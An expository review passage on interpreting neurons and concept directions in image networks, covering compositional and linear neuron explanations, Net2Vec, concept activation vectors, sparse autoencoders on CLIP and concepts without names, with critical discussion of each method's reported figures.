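"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" uses logical combinations of concepts to label neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Network Dissection had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general. The layer's average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to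 0.099 with up to ten.

Some improvement in fit is inevitable as formulas get longer, since the best long formula can't fit worse than the best short one. Mu and Andreas's inspection of 128 random neurons by hand is more informative. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Many neurons that look polysemantic under a fixed vocabulary may therefore respond to a single broader concept that the vocabulary has no word for.

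The formulas also may not be the best ones available, because the search drops a concept early if it fits poorly on its own, even if it would fit very well in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best. Even the best formula describes only the neuron's strongest activations.

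Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They removed each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation photograph. They then ordered the photographs by how strongly they activated the neuron:

| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect (%) |
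|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs, as in MILAN) | 0.26 |
| 0.2% (100 photographs, as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5 |
| 2% | 10.2 |
| 10% | 31.4 |
| 50% | 77.5 |

The 100 photographs that activate a neuron most strongly each matter about 7.6 times as much as an average photograph, but they are so few that together they account for only 1.5% of the effect. A label that correctly describes the neuron's strongest activations can therefore miss most of what the neuron does.

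Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p(q_i \mid x)$$

where $p(q_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $q_i$ appears in image $x$. If a neuron had the description 3 × snow + 1 × dog, the prediction would be 3 for a snowy field, 1 for a dog on grass and 4 for a dog in snow. A real neuron in ResNet-50 behaves much like this. Its strongest activations come from snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and its weaker ones from dog-like animals. Methods that look only at the strongest images miss the dogs.

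For neurons in this layer, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Part of this lead may arise because closely related image-text models wrote the descriptions and tested them. In the later crowd-sourced comparison, which used a different sample of neurons, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was smaller, at 0.19 to 0.16.

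Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means the network's losses stay the same and 0 means the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect's names scored 0.02. So even several well-chosen concepts miss nearly everything about a neuron that matters to the network's output.

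### Several neurons for one concept

The opposite problem is a concept that no single neuron represents well. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single neuron for each labelled concept with a weighted combination of the whole layer. They marked where each activation $a_n$ exceeded its threshold $t_n$, then learned weights to predict which positions $p$ show the concept:

$$M(x,p) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_n w_n\, \mathbb{1}[a_n(x,p) > t_n]\Bigr)$$

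A single neuron is a weighted combination of neurons with one weight set to 1 and the others to 0, so a successfully trained combination must do at least as well as any single neuron on the training images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compared combinations with single neurons on separate images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, combinations equalled or beat the best neuron at outlining 75.7% of concepts and at detecting the presence of 88.1%. The exceptions mostly involved very small objects or concepts with few training images.

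Outlining concepts worked best with about 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These are averages, but they suggest that looking for a single "red" neuron would miss most of what the network represents about red.

A single neuron can also match several concepts. One AlexNet neuron was the best match for sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. However, counting shared neurons exaggerates the problem. Fong and Vedaldi tested how well neurons outlined 682 concepts, and the first layer has only 64 neurons, so each had to be the best match for more than ten concepts on average.

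For about 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, neurons that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. Ranking single neurons is therefore a reasonable way to find those that belong in the combination, as long as the search continues past the top-ranked one. FALCON, a naming method that Bouanani and colleagues discuss, explains groups of neurons because only about 20% of single neurons met its standard for a clear explanation.

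### Directions instead of neurons

If a concept is spread over a layer, researchers can look for a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe the standard method, concept activation vectors. It takes the layer's activations for images with a concept and for other images, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}_q$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the images with the concept. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is then

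$$S_{q,c}(x) = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\, o_c(x) \cdot \mathbf{v}_q$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's activations $\mathbf{a}$. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. If the vector were (1, 0), the sensitivity would simply be the first neuron's gradient. A single neuron is therefore a special case of a direction, and one that the concept's images may not support.

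Concept vectors still depend on which labelled images are used to compute them. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20K and one from PASCAL. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well in each dataset, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, so the vectors were only slightly more alike than unrelated ones. Many directions can separate the same images, and which one the classifier finds may depend on other features of those images.

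Concepts that occur together cause trouble as well. Gupta and Narayanan describe a test in which all vertical lines are red and all horizontal lines green. A network that has learned to tell the lines apart by orientation can still appear sensitive to colour. The proposed remedy is to generate pictures with and without the concept while leaving everything else the same:

$$\text{effect}_q = \mathbb{E}[\,o_c(x) \mid \text{do}(q=1)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,o_c(x) \mid \text{do}(q=0)\,]$$

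"Do" means that the researcher sets the concept instead of observing it. In this case, images of green vertical lines would answer the question. Setting the concept would also help with attributes, if an image generator could reliably produce a woodpecker with a red crown and plain wings.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. An encoder turns a layer's activations $\mathbf{a}$ into a list of features $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

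$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b})\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ while keeping most features at zero. If a neuron responds to both phones and rulers, the autoencoder may give each a separate feature.

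*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests this on CLIP's image network, with at most about 20 active features per image. Its monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. It rescales the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average of the similarity between pairs of images:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{x \ne y} \tilde{a}(x)\,\tilde{a}(y)\,\text{sim}(x,y)}{\sum_{x \ne y} \tilde{a}(x)\,\tilde{a}(y)}$$

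The score here follows the paper's description rather than its printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs and so could not produce scores near 1 for features that are usually inactive. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. When people compared sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

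The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 probably exaggerates the improvement. A CLIP neuron's activations can be positive or negative. If they run from −4 to 4 and most images are near 0, the rescaling gives an ordinary image a weight of 0.5 and the strongest image a weight of 1. Ordinary images are far more numerous, so the score mostly measures how similar random images are. Sparse features avoid this because they give most images a weight of zero. It would be fairer to compare neurons and features using only the images that activate them most strongly.

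Steering provides better evidence that the features have a causal effect. Changing a single feature inserted or suppressed its concept in the answers of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. But CLIP's network here is a transformer, so the result is only indirect evidence about convolutional channels, whose activations usually can't be negative. An autoencoder's features also have no names, so searching them for "red crown" still requires images or text that describe it.

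### Concepts without names

A network may detect things that have no name in any list. Of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected, 28 responded to something that looked consistent but that the labels described awkwardly. The best short formula for one of them was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which nobody had labelled. A person could recognise this pattern from the images but would not find it by searching the vocabulary.

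Comparing classifiers on the CUB dataset gives a rough measure of what labels leave out. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the bird species in each photograph from its attribute labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Errors in the labels explain part of the gap, and yes-or-no labels also discard differences of degree that a network can detect. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches, the accuracy of predicting species from its attribute scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the extra information therefore seems to come from patterns larger than a patch, such as overall shape, or from the surroundings.

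A network may also use concepts that experts haven't thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted directions from its network and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games seemed to lack. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions. The sample was small and practice may explain some of the improvement, but the study suggests that people can learn a concept from examples before anyone names it. An attribute table could not have revealed these concepts, because someone has to know a property before they can add it.

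However, labels have an advantage over unnamed directions because people can check them. Saralajew and colleagues needed CUB's records of where the heads and wings are to show that a network used the head as evidence for wing attributes. An unlabelled feature might have the same fault without anyone noticing.

Specialists also often have a particular question that a list of unfamiliar features doesn't answer, such as whether a melanoma classifier responds to rulers or reddened skin. Labels also let people correct a model, for instance by changing "curved beak" from yes to no. This works only if the score for "curved beak" depends on the beak. If it depends on the species as a whole, the correction won't have the effect the person intended.

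An incomplete list of concepts doesn't have to cover every neuron. Saralajew and colleagues discuss an argument that a model may need some information beyond its labelled concepts to be both accurate and correctable. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to use labels to find the neurons relevant to a known question, then examine the most important neurons that match no label, as Dreyer and colleagues did for the class "ox".
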